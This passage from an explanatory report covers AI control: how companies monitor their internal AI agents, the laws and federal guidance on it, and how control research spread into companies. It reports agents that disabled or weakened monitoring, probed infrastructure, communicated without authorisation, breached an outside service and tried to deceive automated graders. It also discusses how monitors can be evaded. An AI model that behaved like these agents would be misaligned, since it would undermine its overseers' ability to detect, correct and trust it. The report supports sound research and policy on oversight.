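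The other reading is that companies cannot rely on monitoring. Rao (2026) concludes in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that even the safeguards built to contain AI systems are vulnerable to them. The events of June and July also showed a human weakness, since OpenAI received alerts and let the tests continue. Monitoring is also unreliable if a company leaves its monitors off during its most dangerous tests, however good the monitors are.

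OpenAI's review after the breach found that serious unauthorised communication between agents, and probing of its infrastructure, had increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI was monitoring many of its large training runs at the time. If this run was one of them, either the monitors missed the increase or nobody acted on it, and gaps in coverage become a much weaker explanation.

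Wider monitoring coverage and faster responses would probably prevent a great deal of harm from the kind of misbehaviour that caused most of these incidents. The agents at OpenAI acted conspicuously and wrote openly about what they were doing. Some tried to deceive the automated graders, but they described this plainly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found that the attempts did not alter the logs its monitors read. It saw little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

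AI control is meant to work against agents that are trying to avoid detection, and neither the July breach nor the September detection tested this ability. The October disclosure comes closer to a test, and it is a bad sign. Until OpenAI can explain it, the company should not assume that a monitor will stay effective once it is turned on.

### What the public record leaves out

The public learns of an incident only if somebody notices it, recognises what it is and discloses it. The known cases therefore tend to have left obvious traces, such as a victim, a failed server or missing jobs. An agent that quietly put a flaw into training code might leave no such traces.

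Disclosure is also largely the company's choice. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for reporting such cases and came with six reports covering the previous six months. Two months later, California sued the company. The state's complaint refers to at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia, and alleges that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents, most of which had not been public before. OpenAI rejects the claim that it systematically neglects safety, and says all major developers face these risks. The two counts may cover different things, and no court has tested the allegations yet. But if the complaint is even roughly right, published reports are a poor guide to how often incidents happen.

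A rise in disclosed incidents is also ambiguous, because it could mean that agents are behaving worse or that companies have started looking harder. Anthropic found its January case by searching old transcripts, so its count of known incidents rose without any change in how its current models behaved.

Companies could estimate how many incidents they miss by searching the same records in two independent ways. Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents, a separate search finds 20, and 10 appear in both lists. The second search found 10 of the monitor's 40, which suggests that it finds about a quarter of all incidents. Since it found 20, the total would be about 80. The two searches together found 50, leaving about 30 undetected. This method gives too low a total if the same incidents are hard for both searches to find. Careful concealment would have that effect, so the estimate is best treated as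 a minimum.

This requires complete records, which even invited investigators may not get at first. METR (2026) noted gaps in the data during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI invited METR's staff back in mid-August to work with a more complete set of transcripts.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes monitoring as one of several ways to study its models, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and says each has shortcomings. Outside assessors may soon be able to say more about the size of these shortcomings. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Apollo can study only models and training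 periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

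## What laws and government guidance require

California's SB 53, the first American law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use, and it lets the state sue a company that breaks its own published rules. It does not require companies to monitor their own agents. In October 2026, three federal agencies gave much more detailed advice on monitoring agents during training and testing, but the advice is not legally binding.

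### Internal use under SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model can qualify even if the company never releases it.

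Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of a few specified ways, such as evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore covers the danger that AI control is meant to address, but only when the harm would be that large.

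Two of the ten topics in the framework concern internal use. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Monitoring would be an obvious measure to describe under the second topic, but the company chooses what to write.

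That choice affects what the state can enforce. Suppose one company writes that its monitors read every action its coding agents take, while another writes that it monitors agents where appropriate. If both read only 10% of the actions, the first has violated its framework and the second probably hasn't. SB 53 therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

The law provides some protection against this. Outsiders can see vague wording and criticise it, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. The ban covers statements outside the framework too, so it could apply to a risk report that makes a false claim about monitoring. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made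 in good faith.

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum was $10 million before late amendments, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. At the current level, a company is more likely to worry about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

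### What goes to the state

SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the company makes it available to third parties. For internal use, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office.

These summaries are confidential. The same late amendments removed the internal assessments from public disclosure, and the law exempts them from public records requests. Secrecy lets a company describe a weakness in its monitoring without telling everyone how to exploit it, but somebody in the state government then needs the time and expertise to question what the company sends. The law requires the office to review incident reports from developers but does not require it to review the summaries.

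The law also does not list the summaries among the documents that the office may pass to legislators, the governor and federal agencies. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but that report need not cover the internal-use assessments. Anthropic's public risk reports therefore give outsiders more information about internal agents than SB 53 would.

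SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. The protection might well cover a member of a monitoring team who found that the monitors were off during a dangerous test, but an engineer who noticed the same thing while doing unrelated work might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

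### Which incidents companies must report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is so narrow that most known incidents of 2026 probably fall outside it.

Three of the four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The July breach of Hugging Face was serious but caused no known deaths or injuries. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

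OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its monitoring system during ordinary coding. This incident comes closest to the fourth category, but whether it qualifies depends on whether the agents deceived the company and how much danger this revealed. If a reporting rule depends on such judgements, some early warnings that it should cover will go unreported.

### The dispute over Anthropic's compliance framework

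On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan is a new document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said it would use this framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

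In a list of complaints that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the scaling policy and says it "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If he is right, California can do little to hold Anthropic to any particular safeguard on its internal agents.

Anthropic's own summary of the framework lists sabotage and loss of control among the risks covered, and it mentions capability tiers, safeguards, security for model weights and incident response. It does not mention internal deployment, but the full document may contain provisions that the summary omits, so Calvin's claim remains unconfirmed.

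SB 53 requires the framework to address internal use, so omitting the subject would break the law. But Anthropic could have followed the law even if Calvin's complaint is right, because the framework could describe the company's approach to internal risks in general terms without committing it to anything specific.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin at length and, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, defended both the compliance framework and the rewritten scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. The need for flexibility is a fair reason not to name a particular monitor in a legal document, but a much weaker reason to avoid any binding provision on internal models, such as a duty to publish monitoring coverage.

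Having two documents also makes it unclear whether the promises in the scaling policy, such as the 30-day deadline for analysing riskier internal models, are enforceable under SB 53. Anthropic would presumably argue that they aren't, since it has designated the other document as its legal framework. But the law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that the scaling policy fits that definition too.

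When Anthropic published the framework, it said the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its old promise about pausing. SB 53 does not forbid a company from weakening its rules if it publishes and explains the change.

### The European Union's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Loss of control is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the code's safety chapter, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation.

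METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample company policy based mainly on that chapter. In it, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, power-seeking, and models that create or improve other models by themselves. This definition fits AI control better than SB 53's because it starts from the loss of human authority and does not require a minimum number of casualties.

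The AI Act's duties for these models apply to companies that place them on the EU market. The Code asks those companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, so it covers internal testing of a model intended for European customers. It is less clear what obligations a company has to regulators for a model that it keeps for its own researchers. This is a practical problem because, in August 2026, Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2.

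METR's example includes strong rules for internal agents. Before using a model capable of sabotage, the company would have to monitor the model's chain of thought automatically, limit its permissions, and scan code and training data for signs of tampering. People would oversee high-stakes decisions. A red team would test the company's safety case, and the company would announce that the model had reached this level of capability, even if it never released the model.

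But METR says that the Code does not prescribe these risk levels or their safeguards, and warns that the safeguards may not be enough. A company could therefore adopt the example, but the EU does not require it to. If a company published the same text as its SB 53 framework, California could enforce it.

California's law, SB 53, has already influenced METR's template. The August 2025 version, drawn mainly from the Code, had no separate section on risk reports for internal use. METR (2025) added one in November, after the law passed.

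### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. California usually allows 15 days. A shorter deadline helps only if the company is looking for incidents. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January case involving Opus 4.6, and no reporting deadline would have started before then.

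Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. These could fill the biggest gap in California's SB 53, which requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to hire any. The audits' value for AI control will depend on whether auditors test the monitors or only check that the company followed its own procedures.

### Federal guidance on control incidents

The most detailed government advice on monitoring came on 16 October 2026, when three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They use the term "super intelligence", or SI, throughout because an executive order directed them to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according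 to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance is therefore not limited to a future, more powerful technology.

An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or on human oversight. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* contrasts this, where the AI system is the source of the problem, with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where the computer system is the target. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

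This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, and probably the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, even if neither injured anyone. The federal definition is therefore much more useful than California's for learning from early failures, but reporting control incidents under it is voluntary unless another law requires a report.

The agencies recommend that operators:

- give agents only the access they need, and restrict their network connections;
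- watch the model, the software that runs it, the computer and the network, with some of the monitoring in real time;
- keep agents away from the monitors and their logs, and test the monitors adversarially;
- plan how to shut agents down after unintended activity or if a monitor fails;
- keep the evidence, and have people and models from a different family check the important facts;
- restart only after confirming that the safeguards work and that senior leaders accept the remaining risk.

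Several of these measures would have helped in 2026. For example, a rule to verify monitoring before restarting would have given OpenAI's staff a reason to stop and check before they resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The advice to use a different family of models also addresses a weakness in Anthropic's system, where Claude models monitor other Claude models. However, the agencies give that advice for investigations after an incident, not for routine monitoring.

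The agencies suggest that operators recovering from an incident replay the recorded activity to confirm that stronger controls would have caught it, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. For incidents during training, they warn against recovery methods that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is particularly for agents that have not yet been deployed, including those with reduced safeguards and "other high-risk, non-public systems". Google DeepMind's deployment safeguards leave out this pre-deployment stage. The guidance is less directly aimed at agents that employees use for everyday coding, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.

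In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive at Mitiga objects that the guidance addresses the companies running the agents and offers little to potential victims. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half affected an outside party. He also wants operators to monitor the accounts and access tokens that agents use.

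The second point is useful because the owner of an outside system can keep a record that the agent cannot alter. His first point is too harsh if he means that the agencies forgot the victims, because the agencies ask operators to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts. But operators may not do so promptly. In one case he cites, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach.

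He also objects that the definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions or by a deliberate backdoor in the model. The exclusion makes sense for studying misalignment, because in those cases the agent was following someone's orders. But responders may not know the cause when the first alert arrives, so they should contain the agent before classifying the incident.

NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide and examine how monitoring and logging need to change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond.

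The voluntary practices may still have some legal effect. The National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. SB 53 also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards and industry best practices. A company that ignored the federal advice might therefore have to explain why, even though the advice is voluntary.

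### The White House accord and federal preemption

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it would cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so a company could disregard an unwelcome audit without breaking the law. The accord could still help if the auditors test how companies monitor their agents and publish what they find.

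A federal law could change much more, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state law only if it enacted a federal system at least as strong as the strictest measures in the company's own proposal. Even then, Anthropic wanted the override limited to specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that passing the draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law. Calvin objects that the draft would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous deployment. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have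 handled the matter better.

For internal agents, the important question is whether any such bill keeps the duties SB 53 already imposes on internal use. A federal law that regulated only public releases could leave companies with fewer obligations than they have now, even if its release tests were strict.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Legal force | Reach over internal use | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
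| California's SB 53 | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Companies must describe how they manage internal risks, follow their own framework and send the state confidential summaries; no direct duty to monitor agents | 1 January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with the binding AI Act | Covers loss of control and development before release; less clear for models that stay inside the company | Published July 2025 |
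| New York's RAISE Act | Binding once in force | None yet; will require safety protocols and incident reports from large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | Depends on whether the annual audits examine internal safeguards | Audits from 2028 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Voluntary | Recommends monitoring agents during training and evaluation, including non-public ones | 16 October 2026 |
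| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditing, with no penalty for falling short | 29 September 2026 |

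## How the idea moved from researchers to companies

By October 2026, when three American agencies recommended monitoring AI agents, the largest AI companies had been monitoring some of their own for about a year. One obvious source of the idea is Redwood Research's work on AI control, which dates from December 2023. The public record ties that work closely to Google DeepMind, fairly closely to Anthropic and only loosely to OpenAI.

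### Advisers, officials and job moves

Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies the nonprofit advises on misaligned agents. Redwood has an interest in sounding influential, so its own list is modest evidence of its influence. Redwood had also worked with Anthropic on a study showing that Claude sometimes hides misaligned intentions.

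Redwood's contact with OpenAI is harder to trace. In February 2025, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, presented control to security specialists in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (Kolter, 2025), dated one day later, he discussed AI security and loss of control with Kolter, an OpenAI board member. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed its plans as a result.

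The British government provided another route through what is now the AI Security Institute, which it set up in November 2023, a month before Redwood's paper. In 2025 the institute was hiring for a control team. The institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists one aim as building test environments that mirror the code and infrastructure of leading AI companies, which would be difficult without those companies' help. The institute also worked with Redwood on a sketch of a safety case based on control. Its publication list includes a paper on evaluating control measures from April 2025, a software library for control experiments from October and a test of monitors for coding agents from December.

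The AI Security Institute now has a Control Red Team that tests companies' control measures. *Sub Team Lead*, an undated job advertisement for that team, lists Redwood, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as collaborators. The advertisement refers to the work from December 2025, so the collaboration with OpenAI may have begun after OpenAI started monitoring its agents.

Researchers also joined AI companies. Fabien Roger went from Redwood to Anthropic, where he works on AI control, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Tomek Korbak, who had worked on control at the AI Security Institute, monitors agents for misalignment at OpenAI, according to his MATS profile. Google DeepMind hired Erik Jenner in February 2025, and his MATS profile describes his focus as AI control.

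These moves brought knowledge into the companies, but few people work in the field. MATS says fellows in its Anthropic-mentored stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. With so few places to work, their staff would overlap somewhat even if the research had not persuaded any company.

### Google DeepMind's second line of defence

Google DeepMind's framework mentioned control evaluations in February 2025. Two months later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gave control a much larger place in the company's plans. The paper makes control the second line of defence after alignment training, and notes that people often call this defence "AI control".

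The paper takes "significant inspiration from computer security" for this second line of defense and treats the model as an untrusted insider. Agents would get narrow permissions, and the company would log and audit their work. A cheap monitor would check all of this work first and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable and expensive monitors.

Shah and colleagues thought the company would need this once developers could no longer argue that their models were unable to cause severe harm. They thought that argument could still be made for models of early 2025, but warned that it might soon stop applying. A safety case based on control would then have to hold even if the monitors were also misaligned and deliberately failed to report what they detected.

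The paper is a self-described research agenda, so it is poor evidence of what Google DeepMind was doing at the time. But it shows that safety researchers and security staff were already writing the plan together. Its authors include Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, and Four Flynn, who runs security and privacy.

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, June 2026) presented the AI Control Roadmap, the company's plan for its own agents. The acknowledgements include Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, and Alan Cooney, whom the AI Security Institute lists as its head of autonomous systems and control (*Alan Cooney*). Jenner co-wrote the roadmap, as did Mary Phuong, whose 2025 talk made the case for control inside companies.

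### Four explanations against the dates

Persuasion by researchers is one possible reason why companies adopted these measures. Companies might also have extended their existing security practice, responded to the growing number of agents they use, or acted under pressure from incidents and law. Each explanation predicts a different order of events. These are the main steps to explain:

| Date | Step |
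|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework becomes the first to mention control |
| By August 2025 | Anthropic monitors most internal use of Claude Code |
| About October 2025 | OpenAI starts monitoring internal coding, judging by the five months of data it later reported |
| March 2026 | OpenAI discloses this monitoring |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind publishes its roadmap, having analysed a million coding tasks |
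| August 2026 | OpenAI requires monitoring in training and evaluations where its more capable models use tools; Anthropic extends its monitoring to most other agent use |
| October 2026 | OpenAI announces wider coverage |

Some of these dates are when a company published something, which can be months after the work began. The order of the dates can therefore distinguish between explanations whose timing differs by a year, but not by a few weeks.

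If researchers persuaded the companies to adopt control, written plans should come before working systems, and the companies in closest contact with researchers should move first. The early record fits this explanation well. Google DeepMind wrote about control 14 months after Redwood's paper and cited it. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of a conference that Redwood runs with the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that Anthropic had a dedicated control team by about spring 2025. Anthropic was monitoring Claude Code by that summer.

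Persuasion alone explains later events less well. Google DeepMind hired a control researcher in February 2025 but removed the passage on control evaluations from its framework that September. OpenAI, the company with the least documented contact with Redwood, was monitoring tens of millions of sessions by early 2026.

The idea that safeguards for internal agents grew out of existing security practice is hard to test by date, because companies had logs and access limits long before 2023. If it is right, the safeguards should appear as soon as agents get credentials, and they should probably cover the same systems the security department already covers. The events of July 2026 are evidence against the second prediction, because OpenAI's ordinary security tools were running during the hacking tests but its misalignment monitors were not.

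If growing internal use of agents led companies to monitor them, monitoring should start once agents do a lot of real work, and in the busiest tools first. This explanation fits the middle of the table best. Anthropic's first monitors appeared while Claude's share of the company's code was rising, and all three companies began with coding agents. It also accounts for what the companies missed, since a hacking test involves much less activity than everyday programming but can be far more dangerous. It does not explain why Google DeepMind wrote about control in February 2025, when agents still did little of the work.

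If incidents drive change, it should come suddenly and soon after them. The changes of August 2026 fit this pattern, since they followed the Hugging Face breach within weeks. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said it would spend significantly more computing power on reading its models' reasoning. CNN's Gold also reports that the company expanded its monitoring as a result. The cause of these changes is about as clear as it could be, but the breach cannot explain anything companies did before July.

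The evidence for legal pressure is weaker. California passed SB 53 in autumn 2025, around the time OpenAI started monitoring, and the law took effect about three months before OpenAI disclosed that monitoring. The timing suggests the law may have had some influence, but SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it manages internal risks, and Anthropic's monitoring was running before the law passed. The federal guidance of October 2026 came after the companies' August changes, so it partly described what companies had already begun to do.

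The dates suggest that both research and practical need led companies to adopt control. Researchers probably got it into Google DeepMind's plans before the company had much practical need for it. Monitoring grew large when agents started doing much of the coding, and an embarrassing breach led to monitoring of training and evaluations as well. Most of this monitoring might have begun at about the same time without the earlier research. The research is more likely to have affected what the monitors look for and how companies test them.

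### Influence or parallel invention

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework cites AI control research, which shows that the company knew the research and wanted to credit it. But a company can cite a paper in support of something it would have done anyway.

Shared terms are weaker evidence because they are easy to adopt. An Anthropic job advertisement lists "AI Control" as a hiring area for its London team, and Google DeepMind used the phrase in the title of its roadmap. The terms still suggest that these companies see themselves as working on the same problem as the researchers.

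Researchers who joined AI companies could have brought the idea with them. Jenner joined Google DeepMind 16 months before the roadmap, so he had time to shape it. Korbak's profile does not list when he joined OpenAI, so he may have helped design its monitors or arrived later to improve an existing system.

The best evidence that companies took the idea from researchers would be a design choice that security practice alone would not suggest. Review by several layers of increasingly careful readers is not such a choice, because security teams can arrive at it without considering misalignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them. In an early 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Shlegeris himself compared his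 proposed escalation process to the way a software company responds to hackers.

Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that probably less than 1% of employees at a company like Google are spies, whereas copies of one model tend to be misaligned together. This difference affects who should review a model's work. If 1% of employees are dishonest and a company picks two at random, the chance that both are dishonest is about 1 in 10,000. If a model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and a copy of it does the review, the chance that both are misaligned is still about 1 in 100. An ordinary two-person rule loses nearly all its value when the second reviewer is a copy, so a control researcher would look for a different reviewer.

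In Google DeepMind's roadmap, Shah and Flynn describe trusted AI systems as supervisors and grade models by their ability to evade detection. As that ability rises, the company would rely less on models' written reasoning, which it can read today but perhaps not next year, and more on their behaviour and possibly their inner workings. An insider-threat programme for human staff would have little reason to plan for such a change. The roadmap also includes a measure of recall, the fraction of misaligned behaviour that the monitors catch.

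OpenAI made a different choice and built its monitor on GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The monitor reads an agent's actions and reasoning after a session ends and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. *ControlConf 2026* describes OpenAI's monitors as frontier models. The company seems to have wanted the most capable monitor it could get, and a security team with no interest in trusted monitoring might well have chosen the same. OpenAI's decision to look for misalignment still suggests some influence from safety research, though the idea could have come from its own safety researchers rather than from Redwood.

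Companies also had a strong practical reason to monitor agents, whether or not they worried about misalignment. Shah and Flynn report that most events flagged by Google DeepMind's monitor came from agents that misunderstood a task or were too eager to finish it. The work helped the company build a live monitor that catches problems such as accidental data deletion by its Gemini Spark agent.

Control research and security are not fully separate, because control research borrowed heavily from security. Shah told Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, that the company borrows from a field that already deals with malicious employees, but that AI is "systematically different from humans". The roadmap's catalogue of threats follows ATT&CK, a standard list of hackers' methods kept by the nonprofit MITRE. Flynn gave Kahn an example of a security practice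 that doesn't work for AI agents. Companies usually set an employee's access by job, but one agent may do parts of many jobs within an hour, so he wants permissions that change with each task.

Google DeepMind adopted the research and combined it with its own security work. Anthropic probably did too, since it had an early control team and collaborated with Redwood, and at least one Redwood researcher moved there. OpenAI is at least as likely to have developed its approach in parallel as to have adopted the research. A dated internal design document explaining the choice of monitor would be better evidence of where a company's approach came from than acknowledgements.

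### What ten people can do inside a hurried company

Researchers could also influence a company without convincing its leaders. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and does not take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. These employees have some freedom to start projects but little political capital, and the company keeps them only as long as letting them work is easier than firing them.

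Those ten people could gather evidence of the danger, put safeguards in place and do alignment research. Their safeguards would have to use few resources; Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's computing power. The safeguards also could not slow colleagues' work, because colleagues would get rid of any that did. He therefore favours techniques whose complexity only the small team has to handle. Outsiders could help by developing methods in advance for the ten to use. He concludes that ten such people are much better than none.

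The strongest reply in the comments on *Ten people on the inside* was presumably from Rohin Shah, since another commenter calls the writer Rohin and the writer mentions experience at Google. He argued that almost nothing useful can be done without affecting everyone else's workflow, because even getting information means bothering other people. He also expected the group to get closer to 0.3% of the computing power than 3%, and doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much.

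At the 20% overhead that OpenAI later estimated for its monitoring, a group that devoted 3% of the company's computing power to monitoring could cover agents that use 15% of that power. With 0.3%, it could cover only 1.5%. To cover more, it would have to check only a sample of the agents' work or use a monitor that needs much less computing power.

But the same commenter could imagine an exception for monitoring internal use after the fact, which he thought would disrupt some workflows, but probably not by much. This was a good prediction, as companies started with this kind of control, which requires the least from other employees. OpenAI's monitor reads sessions after they end, Anthropic's main monitors work offline, and Google DeepMind's prototype reviews coding tasks with a delay.

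That supports Shlegeris's view about which measures to prepare, though these companies do not match his scenario. All three had more than ten people working on safety and some support from their leaders. The later steps also needed far more authority than the ten people in his scenario would have. For example, OpenAI stopped its frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days in September 2026, which a small group with no political capital could not have done.

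Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he now sees much of the problem as a list of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard. He had also become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies would have the time or will to carry out. *ControlConf 2026* reports that a talk at the April 2026 conference offered a similar hypothesis, that progress is limited more by companies' unwillingness to give up some capability for safety than by a shortage of techniques. Events after July support this, since OpenAI already had the monitors but made their use compulsory in the most dangerous work only after a breach.

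### Whether control excuses continued deployment

Phuong worries that control may make companies too comfortable. A stronger form of this worry is that control researchers give companies an answer when somebody asks them to stop using a model they have failed to align, and so help them avoid the decision they ought to make.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shlegeris replies that most companies would not stop anyway. He expects them to reach very capable AI without being able to put the chance of scheming below 5%. He thinks stopping alone could also be dangerous if a company's competitors are careless or governments have failed to coordinate, and he wants companies to have some option between using the models unprotected and giving them up. He calls this harm reduction.

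The reply is right about a company that would have used the risky model regardless. For a company that might have stopped, suppose the chance of it using the model is *q* without control measures and 100% with them. If control removes a fraction *e* of the risk from using the model, it lowers the overall risk only when 1 − *e* is less than *q*. If the company had a 90% chance of going ahead anyway, control has to remove more than 10% of the risk. If the chance was only 20%, control has to remove more than 80%. This calculation leaves out what competitors do, which is a large part of Shlegeris's case.

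Recent behaviour suggests that *q* is high. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026 because of what competitors might do, and did not cite better monitoring as the reason. Control can also make stopping more likely. OpenAI's September pause began with an alert from its own monitors, without which the training run might have continued. Shlegeris expects a similar effect from catching a model in a serious attempt at harm, since one clear case would show that no copy of that model should be trusted.

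The objection becomes stronger as models improve. The AI Security Institute says that control methods do not reliably scale past a certain level of capability, because the work becomes too hard for human auditors. A company that relies on control measures to justify using a model should therefore say in advance at what point those measures would no longer be enough. Shah and Flynn tie stronger safeguards to each rise in a model's abilities, but they do not say at what level Google DeepMind would stop using the model.
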